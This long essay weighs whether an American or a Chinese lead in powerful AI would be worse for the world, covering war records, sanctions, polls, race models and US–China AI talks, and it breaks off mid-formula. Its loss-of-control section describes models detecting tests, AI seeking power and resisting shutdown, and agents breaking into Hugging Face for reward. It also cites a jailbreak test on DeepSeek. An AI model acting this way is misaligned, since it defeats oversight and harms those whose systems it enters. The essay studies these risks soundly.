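Kushi and Toft (2023), in *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, counted almost 400 American military interventions since 1776, half of them between 1950 and 2019. Their broad definition includes threats, displays of force and covert operations (Responsible Statecraft, *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history*, 2022). There seems to be no count of Chinese interventions using the same definition, so it is fairer to compare wars.

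Since 1945 the United States has fought large wars in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq (twice) and Afghanistan, and many smaller ones. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that the wars after 2001 directly killed more than 900,000 people, including those killed by all sides, and drove at least 38 million from their homes. The United States and Israel began the war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried 20% of the world's oil, according to *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. People in countries that had no part in the war paid more for fuel.

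Xi told President Biden in 2021 that China had not started a conflict since 1949. That claim is misleading, as Radio Free Asia (2024), a broadcaster funded by the American government, said. UCDP, a research programme at Uppsala University that records armed conflicts, lists China's part in the Korean War, fighting with India, Burma and the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and a conflict with Vietnam that included a Chinese invasion in 1979 and continued on and off until 1988. China also sent its army into Tibet in 1950. But it has fought no war since the 1980s. RAND's *China's Military Interventions* describes a newer pattern, which began with anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden and a supporting base in Djibouti.

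For people who live far from China's borders, the United States clearly has a more violent record than China. Some of that violence protected other countries. American troops defended South Korea after North Korea invaded in 1950, while China fought for the North, and they drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

Critics of the United States often point to Indonesia. In October 1965 a group of officers killed six generals, and General Suharto took command of the army and blamed the Indonesian Communist Party. Over the following months soldiers and militias killed at least 500,000 people. Declassified cables show that the American embassy knew about the killings while the United States was helping the army, and an embassy official passed on lists of party members' names. Suharto and his officers had their own reasons to act, so critics who say that Washington installed him go too far. But the United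 States knowingly helped people who were committing mass murder, and it supported Suharto for most of the three decades he ruled.

Indonesia was one of many cases. Lindsey O'Rourke counted more than 60 covert American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Some attempts targeted elected governments, including those in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in the early 1970s. Research on the democratic peace mostly misses such cases because it counts open wars.

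China supported fewer foreign dictators, but one of them, Pol Pot, was among the worst of the century. His Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians from 1975 to 1979, by most estimates. Voice of America, which is also funded by the American government, quotes the historian Diep Sophal as calling China the regime's "sole critical supporter" in those years. China invaded Vietnam for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, and both China and the United States voted to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations.

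### Allies, neighbours and sanctions

The United States has defence treaties with about 50 countries, and China has one, with North Korea. Most American allies joined by choice, and they have been able to change their minds. France told American troops to leave in 1966, and the Philippine Senate refused to renew the lease on a large naval base in 1991. The Americans left both times. But the United States has kept its base at Guantánamo Bay against the Cuban government's wishes for more than sixty years. American allies have also become warier. Gallup's *US Leadership Approval* shows that approval of American leadership in NATO countries fell by 14 points in 2025, to 21%.

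China puts more pressure on its neighbours' territory than the United States does. It claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. It also claims most of the South China Sea, where it has put missiles and fighter jets on artificial islands. In 2016, in a case brought by the Philippines, an international tribunal ruled that China's broadest claims to the sea had no legal basis, and China ignored the ruling. The United States also ignored a 1986 ruling by the International Court of Justice that it had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua.

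Sullivan (2014) studied five occasions between 1962 and 1988 when China used force over territory, three of them against Vietnam. But the political scientist Taylor Fravel found that China had compromised in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. People in Taiwan, the Philippines and northern India have good reason to fear a stronger China, but people in Brazil or Nigeria have less, because China does not want their territory.

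American sanctions reach much further than Chinese ones, because banks everywhere need access to dollars. In 2024 the Washington Post found that the United States had some kind of sanctions on a third of the world's countries. In 2025 the United States also sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, who then had trouble using banks and credit cards. China more often blocks imports from a country without announcing a reason. It bought much less Norwegian salmon after Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, and it restricted Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid. Powerful AI would let either government watch trade and payments more closely and punish more people for what they say.

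### Conduct without a rival

China's restraint since the 1980s may not predict how a dominant China would behave, because the United States was stronger throughout. The United States had no equal for about two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Tufts University's *Military Intervention Project* points out that one might have expected American interventions to become rarer. Kushi and Toft's totals imply that they became more common, rising from about 2.4 a year between 1950 and 1990 to about 3.4 a year between 1991 and 2019. So having no rival made the United States more willing to intervene. But it did not annex the countries it defeated, and it withdrew its troops from Iraq in 2011 after the two governments failed to agree on terms for keeping them there.

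An ordinary lead in AI might produce more of the same. Better evidence of how each government would use a decisive advantage is how it has treated people who could neither resist it nor vote it out. The American record is mixed. The United States conquered the Philippines in a war that began in 1899. At least 200,000 Filipino civilians died during the war, mostly from hunger and disease, and the country did not become independent until 1946. The American occupation of Japan introduced a democratic constitution and ended after seven years, though the United States kept Okinawa until 1972.

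China promised Tibet autonomy in 1951 and Hong Kong in 1984, and broke both promises. Together with the camps in Xinjiang, this gives it a worse record than America's since 1945. But Beijing regards all three places as part of China, and might settle for obedience from foreigners without governing them. The better parts of the American record also come from governments that faced stronger courts and a stronger Congress than Trump does. On balance, outsiders have more to fear from a decisive Chinese advantage than from a decisive American one. Many of them have more to fear from the United States, though, if the lead only strengthens its armed forces.

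### World opinion

On the whole, people outside the two countries do not want American leadership. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, by Ray, Vigers and Ritter, reports Gallup's 2025 surveys of more than 130 countries, which found China ahead by its widest margin in nearly twenty years. In 45% of the countries, more people disapproved than approved of each power. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) drew on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries and found the United States more popular than China in only six. The Rockefeller Foundation's poll of more than 35,000 people, which Reuters reported in September, gave closer results.

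Pew has also asked about AI directly. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, most of them rich. Interviews outside the United States took place between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covered 13,696 adults in 12 other countries, most of them middle-income. The figures for approval, interference and trust are medians across countries, so half the countries had higher figures and half had lower ones.

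| Question | Where and when | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of its leadership | More than 130 countries, 2025 | 31% | 36% | – |
| Comfortable with it leading in world affairs | 34 countries, July to August 2026 | 39% | 37% | 55% |
| Consider it a major threat | 34 countries, July to August 2026 | 34% | 30% | – |
| Think it interferes in other countries | 17 middle-income countries, February to May 2026 | 75% | 45% | – |
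| Trust it to regulate AI | 25 mostly rich countries, 2025 | 37% | 27% | 53% |
| Trust it to regulate AI | 12 mostly middle-income countries, February to May 2026 | 35% | 43% | 34% |

The two surveys about AI covered different countries, so they don't show that trust moved from Europe to China in a year. Their results do fit a wider difference between richer and poorer countries. In the Rockefeller poll, 53% of people in developing countries were comfortable with China in a leading role, against 23% in wealthier ones. Countries that have had disputes with China are exceptions. In the Philippines, 81% call the United States a reliable partner and 42% say this of China, while in Pakistan the figures are 36% and 84%. Only 7% of Japanese adults trusted China to regulate AI in 2025.

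Answers also depend on the question's wording. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which respondents rated China above the United States on AI ability but below it on trust. Answers also partly reflect general feelings about a country. In Peru, 57% of people who like China trust it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those who don't.

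Opinions of the United States depend heavily on who is president. In 2023, 57% of Canadians viewed it favourably and 14% viewed China favourably, but by 2026 the figures were 33% and 44%. Gallup's measure of approval reached 49% in 2009, under President Obama, and fell to 30% in Trump's first term. A new president could therefore reverse current opinions. Few of the people surveyed have lived under Chinese rule, and none has lived in a world that China dominated, so the polls are better evidence of how people have experienced American power than of how they would experience Chinese power.

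### Choosing without knowing where you will live

The philosopher John Rawls suggested that people could choose fair rules for a society by imagining that they didn't know what place they would have in it. We can apply the same test to an American or a Chinese lead in AI. Someone equally likely to be anyone alive would have about a 4% chance of being American, a 17% chance of being Chinese and a 79% chance of living somewhere else.

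Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary life would score 60 on average under an American lead and 70 under a Chinese one, perhaps because China would fight fewer wars and sell cheaper technology. Suppose also that the worst outcome is permanent rule by a government nobody can restrain, and that its chance is 10% under an American lead and 20% under a Chinese one. If W is the score of that outcome, the average results are:

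American lead: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × W

Chinese lead: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × W

If W is 0, the Chinese lead is slightly better, by 56 to 54. If W is −20, the two are equal. If W is −100, the American lead is better, by 44 to 36. The more weight someone gives the worst outcome, the stronger the case for an American lead, but only if an American lead carries a lower risk of that outcome.

| Chance of the worst outcome under an American lead | Under a Chinese lead | An American lead is better if W is below |
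|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | −20 |
| 15% | 20% | −100 |
| 19% | 20% | −740 |
| 20% | 20% | Never |
| 1% | 2% | −920 |

As American democracy weakens, the row that applies moves down through the first four. Someone who thinks American institutions would fail as badly as Chinese ones should compare only ordinary lives, and with these scores would choose China. The last row is closer to a lead of a few months, which would give neither country much chance of ruling the world. Wars, trade and sanctions then matter more, unless permanent tyranny would be extremely bad.

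Rawls thought people choosing this way should pick the option whose worst possible result is least bad, however unlikely that result is. That rule doesn't settle the choice here, because a lead by either country could end in tyranny. The economist John Harsanyi preferred to compare averages like the ones above, but calculating them requires probabilities that nobody knows.

Estimates of what ordinary life would be like under an American or a Chinese lead are as uncertain as estimates of the risk of tyranny. Someone who expects ordinary life to be better under an American lead should prefer it as long as it carries no greater risk of tyranny than a Chinese one. An Iraqi might reasonably consider another American invasion the worst outcome and prefer a Chinese lead.

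### Who would share the wealth

Outsiders would also want to know which country would share the wealth from powerful AI. The richest tenth receive nearly half of all pre-tax income in the United States and a little over two-fifths in China, according to estimates from the World Inequality Database. American taxes and benefits narrow the gap more than Chinese ones do, so neither country is a clear model of sharing. How a government treats its own poor is also a weak guide to its generosity abroad, because foreigners can't vote for it or protest outside its offices.

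The United States gave about $63 billion in foreign aid in 2024, more than any other country but only about 0.2% of its national income. The US government estimates that its programme against HIV, which George W. Bush began in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the main aid agency and cancelled more than four-fifths of its programmes. China gives much less aid than the United States but lends much more. The research group AidData counted about $1.3 trillion of Chinese finance for developing countries between 2000 and 2021, mostly loans. The money built railways, ports and power stations, but it left some borrowers with debts they couldn't repay.

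If powerful AI added $10 trillion a year to the leading country's income and it gave away 0.2% of that as foreign aid, people outside the United States and China would get about $3 each a year. Even at 0.7%, the United Nations' target, they would get about $11, which would hardly matter. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

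Poor countries have usually gained more from trade than from aid. In 2024, for example, Pakistan imported cheap Chinese solar panels with a combined capacity of about a third of its electricity grid's. Chinese companies also give away many of their best AI models, and a country that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't need permission to keep using it. American companies mostly rent theirs out, and the Trump administration has already blocked foreigners from using some of them. But Chinese companies have given models away while trying to catch up, and they might stop, or their government might stop them, once China was ahead.

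Rivalry has often made powerful countries more generous. Congress approved the Marshall Plan, which gave Western Europe about $13 billion to rebuild, within weeks of the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948. A country with a decisive advantage would have no rival to compete with for allies, and if AI did most of its work, it would also have less need to buy from other countries.

### A coalition of democracies

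Amodei set out his plan for a coalition of democracies in more detail in June 2026. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and defend each other with AI. They would also spread AI's benefits, for instance by agreeing on how to approve drugs that AI helped develop. Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposed for the United States. Less democratic countries could join by meeting the same standards, and he hopes the whole world would eventually join.

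This would partly answer the worry about American power, because the United States needs some of the other members. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines required for the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. Together, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could withhold machines and chips from a president who used AI to repress people or threaten allies. So far, though, the United States has mostly been the one applying pressure, telling the Dutch where ASML may sell. Each member would also keep full authority over its own affairs, so the others would have no legal power to enforce the standards against the United States.

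The plan offers less to countries that stay outside. Amodei wants the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion to grow. A poor country that can't buy chips may see this as more of a threat than an invitation. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* warns of a security dilemma, in which each side arms to defend itself and the other sees preparations for attack. The essay compares the coalition to the alliances that turned a local conflict into a world war in 1914. Rival blocs don't always end in disaster. The Cold War alliances lasted forty years without such a war, though nuclear weapons and some luck helped.

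Other governments could try to build their own AI. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI. In the Rockefeller poll, 61% of people supported countries working together without either the United States or China. By Kahl's estimates, companies from other countries have about 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. That is twice the Chinese share, yet Chinese developers are only months behind the Americans. But that 20% is scattered among many owners, and no group of governments has agreed to combine it. A joint project would also need years of funding, and the governments providing it would change as often as the American one does.

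Taiwanese and Filipinos have strong reasons to prefer an American lead, while Cuba's government has strong reasons to fear one, though some Cubans might welcome it. Many other countries would probably do best if neither power got far ahead, because they could bargain with both. India did this during the Cold War, when it accepted American grain and Soviet help to build a steelworks. But if two closely matched rivals took risks to get ahead, people everywhere would share the danger without having a say.

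## If nobody controls the AI, and what racing costs

Every comparison between an American and a Chinese lead assumes that whoever builds powerful AI can control it. If nobody can, a laboratory in either country could cause the same disaster, and the health of American democracy would make little difference.

### How people could lose control

Developers shape a model's aims indirectly. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways to train AI, they reward a model when it does what they want. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, many different aims can produce the same behaviour. A model that aims to help people and a model that aims only to collect rewards will act alike as long as helping earns the reward, but may act very differently once it doesn't. Tests can't reliably tell them apart, because the best models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently during one.

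Such an AI wouldn't have to be hostile to be dangerous. Money, computers and influence help with almost any aim, and an AI can't pursue its aim after people have switched it off. A very capable AI would therefore have a reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off. Stephen Hawking compared the danger to a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, even though the engineers wish the ants no harm.

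This argument applies equally to every country, because Chinese and American developers use similar methods and an AI whose aims nobody chose would have no reason to spare the people who built it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, hold this view in a strong form. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit founded in 2000. They think that if companies build superintelligence soon, people will lose control of it by default and will probably die out, because developers barely understand how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them. They rated the dangers of four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

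| Response | Loss of control | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI development together, and use them | Low | Low | Medium |
| The American government races for control of AI worldwide | High | High | High |
| Private companies continue with little regulation | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Medium | High | Medium |

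Barnett and Scher base the American project on the ideas of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. They think it would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI compared with leaving the companies alone. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and depend on the assumptions that superintelligence will arrive before anyone knows how to control it and that people could not correct the first serious failure.

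Rendall and colleagues are less certain. They quote a 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident whether or not power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's existence. In a survey from the same year, 40% of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50% or more. These opinions are weak evidence because nobody has yet seen such an AI. But Rendall and colleagues need only a modest probability for their argument, because the worst outcome would be irreversible.

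In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, according to the research organisation METR. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI already knowingly breaks rules to get rewards. People could still stop these agents, so the incident was far from a permanent loss of control, but OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

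The AI's country of origin would be irrelevant only if loss of control were certain whichever country built it. If the chance were 30% in either country, the difference between the two governments would still matter in the other 70% of cases. The country would also matter if one government were more likely than the other to avoid losing control.

### Whether China would stop a dangerous AI

The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no general, billionaire or religious movement becomes strong enough to challenge it. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a party so intent on keeping power would treat AI it could not control as a threat. Some people who fear loss of control conclude, uncomfortably, that the more obsessed with power the party is, the more they can trust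 it to stop an AI that might take that power away.

The party has the means. It has members inside most large companies, and its regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale within days of Jack Ma's speech. It has also put other goals ahead of fast progress in AI. It turned away most of the H200 chips that Trump had approved, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers whom companies wanted to replace with AI. Neither decision was about loss of control, but a safety framework that Chinese regulators published in September 2025 lists it among the dangers of AI.

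But China's leaders would have to hear about a dangerous AI before they could stop it. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police made him sign a statement that he had spread false claims, and officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. An engineer who caught a model deceiving its testers would also risk punishment for warning colleagues. He could report it privately instead, but each manager and official above him would have a reason to play down the problem before passing it on.

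Shih's argument is also stronger for an AI that is openly out of control than for one that appears loyal. A party that badly wants to stay in power has a strong reason to build an AI that seems likely to keep it there. If the AI only seemed obedient, that same desire could make the party's leaders slower to switch it off. They would be slower still if they thought the United States was about to build one too.

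### Whether the United States would

An American engineer who sees a danger can tell a reporter, a court or a member of Congress. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Within days OpenAI promised not to enforce the agreements. The 2025 California law on large AI developers also protects employees who report serious risks. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published an independent investigation, so other developers could learn from what went wrong. Chinese laboratories may have had similar incidents, but outsiders would be much less likely to hear about them.

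The United States also has more researchers working on how to keep AI under control, and its leading companies disclose more. Advocates of an American lead often point out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations of their models. They also cite a 2025 test in which CAISI tried a known jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training, on DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

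Both figures have limits. A laboratory can test its models without publishing the results, and Chinese companies must submit many of their services to a government assessment that the public never sees. But those assessments deal largely with political content, so they are a poor substitute for tests of dangerous abilities. The jailbreak figure comes from an American government agency and covers one company's model from May 2025. It also measures how easily people could misuse the model, not whether the model would escape control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway.

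In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, while none of the three Chinese companies did better than a D. But two American companies, Meta and xAI, did about as badly as the Chinese ones. The grade that matters most here is for plans to control AI smarter than people, and none of the eight got more than a D for that.

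American openness helps only if somebody acts on the warning. No law gives the federal government a general power to stop a company from training a dangerous model, and Trump spent much of September 2026 rejecting new rules. The United States would probably notice a dangerous AI sooner, but China's government could probably stop one faster once its leaders were convinced. Noticing has to come first, so the United States has a modest advantage. It could easily lose that advantage if its companies were too rushed to act on what they noticed.

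### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the care that AI developers take. In the model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.3, there is a 70% chance of disaster.

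Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, its safety level s and the enmity between the teams e. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that would then be its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which the second team values at s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

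s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Any more caution would tempt the second team to take a bigger risk and win. The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

| Lead in capability | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | If enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

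With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, either doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

The dispute about democracy affects the model through enmity, which measures how bad a government thinks a rival's victory would be. A government that thinks it would be as bad as human extinction has an enmity of 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. A government that thought it mattered less who won would take fewer risks. So the more strongly American and Chinese leaders believe that it matters who wins, the more dangerous the winner's AI is likely to be, whether or not they are right.

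Efforts to lengthen a lead can also increase enmity. If export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity between the two governments from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. The chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. In their model, if each team thinks a rival winning is as bad as a disaster, capability counts for as much as safety, and no team knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Several American companies are close to the front, so a race would continue even if China dropped out. Merging them would reduce the number of competitors but give more power to fewer people.

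Knowing more about a rival can also increase the risk. With two teams and the same assumptions, the average risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows how capable both are, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. This complicates any agreement to slow down, since each side would need to know what the other was doing.

The model shows that competitors who would all prefer a safe AI may still build a dangerous one, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, though in practice some safety work makes a product better, and customers want AI that does what they ask. It also assumes that the teams choose only once and can't make agreements.

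### The case against racing

Advocates of racing often treat it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by being selfish whatever the other does, though both would do better by cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with this view and change two of its numbers. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country:

| Outcome | The advocates' view | After the objections |
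|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Critics see less value in a race between the two countries because they think its advocates underestimate the dangers. Advocates usually hope that researchers will work out how to make AI follow its makers' intentions. But that would not stop someone from misusing an obedient AI, prevent a war, or keep people from gradually handing decisions to machines until they could no longer take them back. Preventing those things requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take more time than a race would allow.

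A race would also make safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a developer that can't stop without falling behind gains little from the results. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrived.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see less value in racing alone because they doubt the winner would gain a decisive advantage. AI companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so a rival might steal the leading model. If AI did improve itself fast enough to leave every rival behind, people would have the least time to check whether they still controlled it. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its own country's if it escaped.

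Advocates of racing can reasonably reply that slowing AI down might also slow safety research. Scientists can't fully study the dangers of very capable AI until it exists, and better AI could do much of the safety research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly right, but point out that faster AI does little to speed up a treaty.

Even with the revised numbers, racing is never worse than restraint if the rival's choice is fixed. If the rival holds back, both are worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether one country's choice affects the other's. If China would certainly race if the United States did, racing would be worth 1 to the United States. Restraint would be worth 3 times the chance that China also held back, so it would be better if that chance were above one in three. Dung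 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, but the calculation shows why China's intentions matter so much.

Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. They find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think American talk of a race could start one. This evidence is less reassuring about the future than about the present. China's leaders may be holding back because they lack chips or don't yet believe in superintelligence, and either could change quickly.

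### War over unfinished AI

If China's leaders believed the United States was months away from a decisive advantage, they would have a reason to attack American data centres or chip supplies first. The United States would have the same reason if China were ahead. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country that races runs a serious risk of war unless its rivals don't know about the project, don't understand what is at stake, or think they can still win.

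None of these conditions is very reassuring. Advocates of an American lead have publicly described the dominance they expect it to bring, and Chinese officials have almost certainly noticed. Data centres that use as much electricity as a city are difficult to hide. And if China still thinks it can win, the race is probably close, which leaves the leader little time to work on safety.

There are also reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over computers that appear to be doing nothing harmful. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A conflict could also begin over Taiwan, where each side already has reasons to fight besides TSMC's chip factories.

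Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from building superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow progress for a time. But if developers learned to protect their systems from hackers, governments could threaten each other only with missiles, and a mistaken report about a data centre could start a war.

### Spending a lead on safety

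Anthropic draws a different lesson from the dangers of a race. Like Aschenbrenner, it thinks a large lead would let the leader slow down when its models become dangerous. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has made the same argument. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this argument, since a longer lead makes the winner safer if enmity between the rivals stays the same.

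In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safety measures were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This supports the claim that developers are more cautious when they are well ahead. But Anthropic's closest competitor is another American company, so a lead over China would not be enough for Anthropic to pause.

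The United States could use its full lead over China for safety only if all its leading developers slowed down together. If the country were seven months ahead of China but its best company were only two months ahead of the next, that company could stop for two months before another American company overtook it. To use all seven months, the companies would have to agree to stop, or the government would have to make them. Chinese developers would also have to take the full seven months to catch up, although they could learn from models the Americans had already released.

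Somebody in charge would also have to choose to use a lead for safety. A president could instead use those months to build weapons, win customers or put pressure on China. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would make safety a priority, and they see little evidence that the Trump administration has done so. A later president might care more about safety, or might end a pause that Trump had begun.

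The extra time must also be long enough to help. If researchers were one experiment away from knowing how to control a new model, a few months would be extremely valuable. Barnett and Scher think the necessary understanding could take decades of research. If so, even the two-year lead Anthropic hopes for would be far too short.

Finally, a lead protects people only from the leader's own mistakes. Seven months later, China would have equally powerful AI, which might also escape. The United States could try to prevent that by force, rely on its own AI to contain the Chinese one, or help China to make its AI safe. Helping would be the least dangerous, and the United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government gains if its rival loses control of AI, so each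 has a selfish reason to share what it learns about safety. China would still have to trust American methods enough to use them, which would be harder after years of competition.

A longer lead therefore helps with safety but doesn't guarantee it. In 2026, evaluators measured a lead of about four to eight months, which would allow a short pause at most.

### The US–China dialogue

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a *trust dilemma*, not a prisoner's dilemma: each would prefer that neither raced, and would race only if it expected the other to. If they are right, the two governments can avoid a race by convincing each other that they are holding back. In 2026 they took a first step towards finding out whether they can do this.

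During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) attributes the difference to Trump's dislike of the word "AI" and reports that the two governments' statements are otherwise almost the same in content. In the passages the article quotes, neither government promised to slow down or to let the other inspect its laboratories.

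On 10 November, a week before Trump was due to meet Xi again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said the two countries would keep competing and should have no illusions about their differences.

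The warning channel could prevent an accidental war. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick explanation would help if someone in Beijing answered the call and believed what they were told. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart.

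Earlier talks had mixed results. Officials from both countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round before Biden left office. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. So the two governments can agree to guard against a specific danger that neither wants, at least when they have to give up little to do so.

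An agreement to limit the most powerful AI would require both countries to give up much more, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such checks because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary commercial AI. But companies now train their most powerful models in the same data centres that serve their customers, so inspectors might struggle to tell a superintelligence project from commercial work. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available computers. Inspections of large data centres might therefore work for some years but not indefinitely.

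Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means of stopping dangerous AI before they agree on whether to use them. Governments would need to know where the large collections of chips are and be able to check what developers do with them. Setting this up would take years, and each government would have to believe that the other's next leader would keep the agreement. Shared tests and incident reports need much less trust, and they could make both countries' AI safer even if neither agreed to slow down.

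## A calculation that combines the arguments

People can doubt American democracy and still want an American lead, or trust it and think the lead isn't worth the danger. A simple model shows how either combination of views can be consistent. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates how the answer changes with the assumptions but can't be used to determine it.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value | Where the evidence is |
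|---|---|---|---|
| c | Chance that people keep control of the AI | 0.7 | "If nobody controls the AI, and what racing costs" |
| d | Chance that the lead is decisive | 0.5 | "How much an early lead would decide" |
| qA | Chance that American control ends in unaccountable rule | 0.3 or 0.7 | "How far American democratic institutions have weakened" and "How AI could turn elected office into lasting rule" |
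| qC | Chance that Chinese control ends in unaccountable rule | 0.95 | "Why a Chinese lead is thought to be worse" |
| k | Worth of unaccountable rule | 0.4 | "Why a Chinese lead is thought to be worse" |

Accountable rule by a country with a decisive lead is worth 1, and loss of control is worth 0. Unaccountable rule is worth k. If k is 0.4, unaccountable rule is bad but better than losing control. If the lead is not decisive, the result is worth 0.6 whichever country leads.

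### The difference between the two leads

If the United States has a decisive lead and the AI stays under control, the result is worth 1 with probability 1 − qA and k with probability qA. The average, weighted by these chances, is 1 − qA(1 − k). Including the chances that the lead is not decisive or that people lose control gives the expected value of an American lead:

c × [d × (1 − qA(1 − k)) + (1 − d) × 0.6]

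The formula for a Chinese lead is the same with qC in place of qA. Subtracting one from the other removes everything the two leads have in common, including the 0.6:

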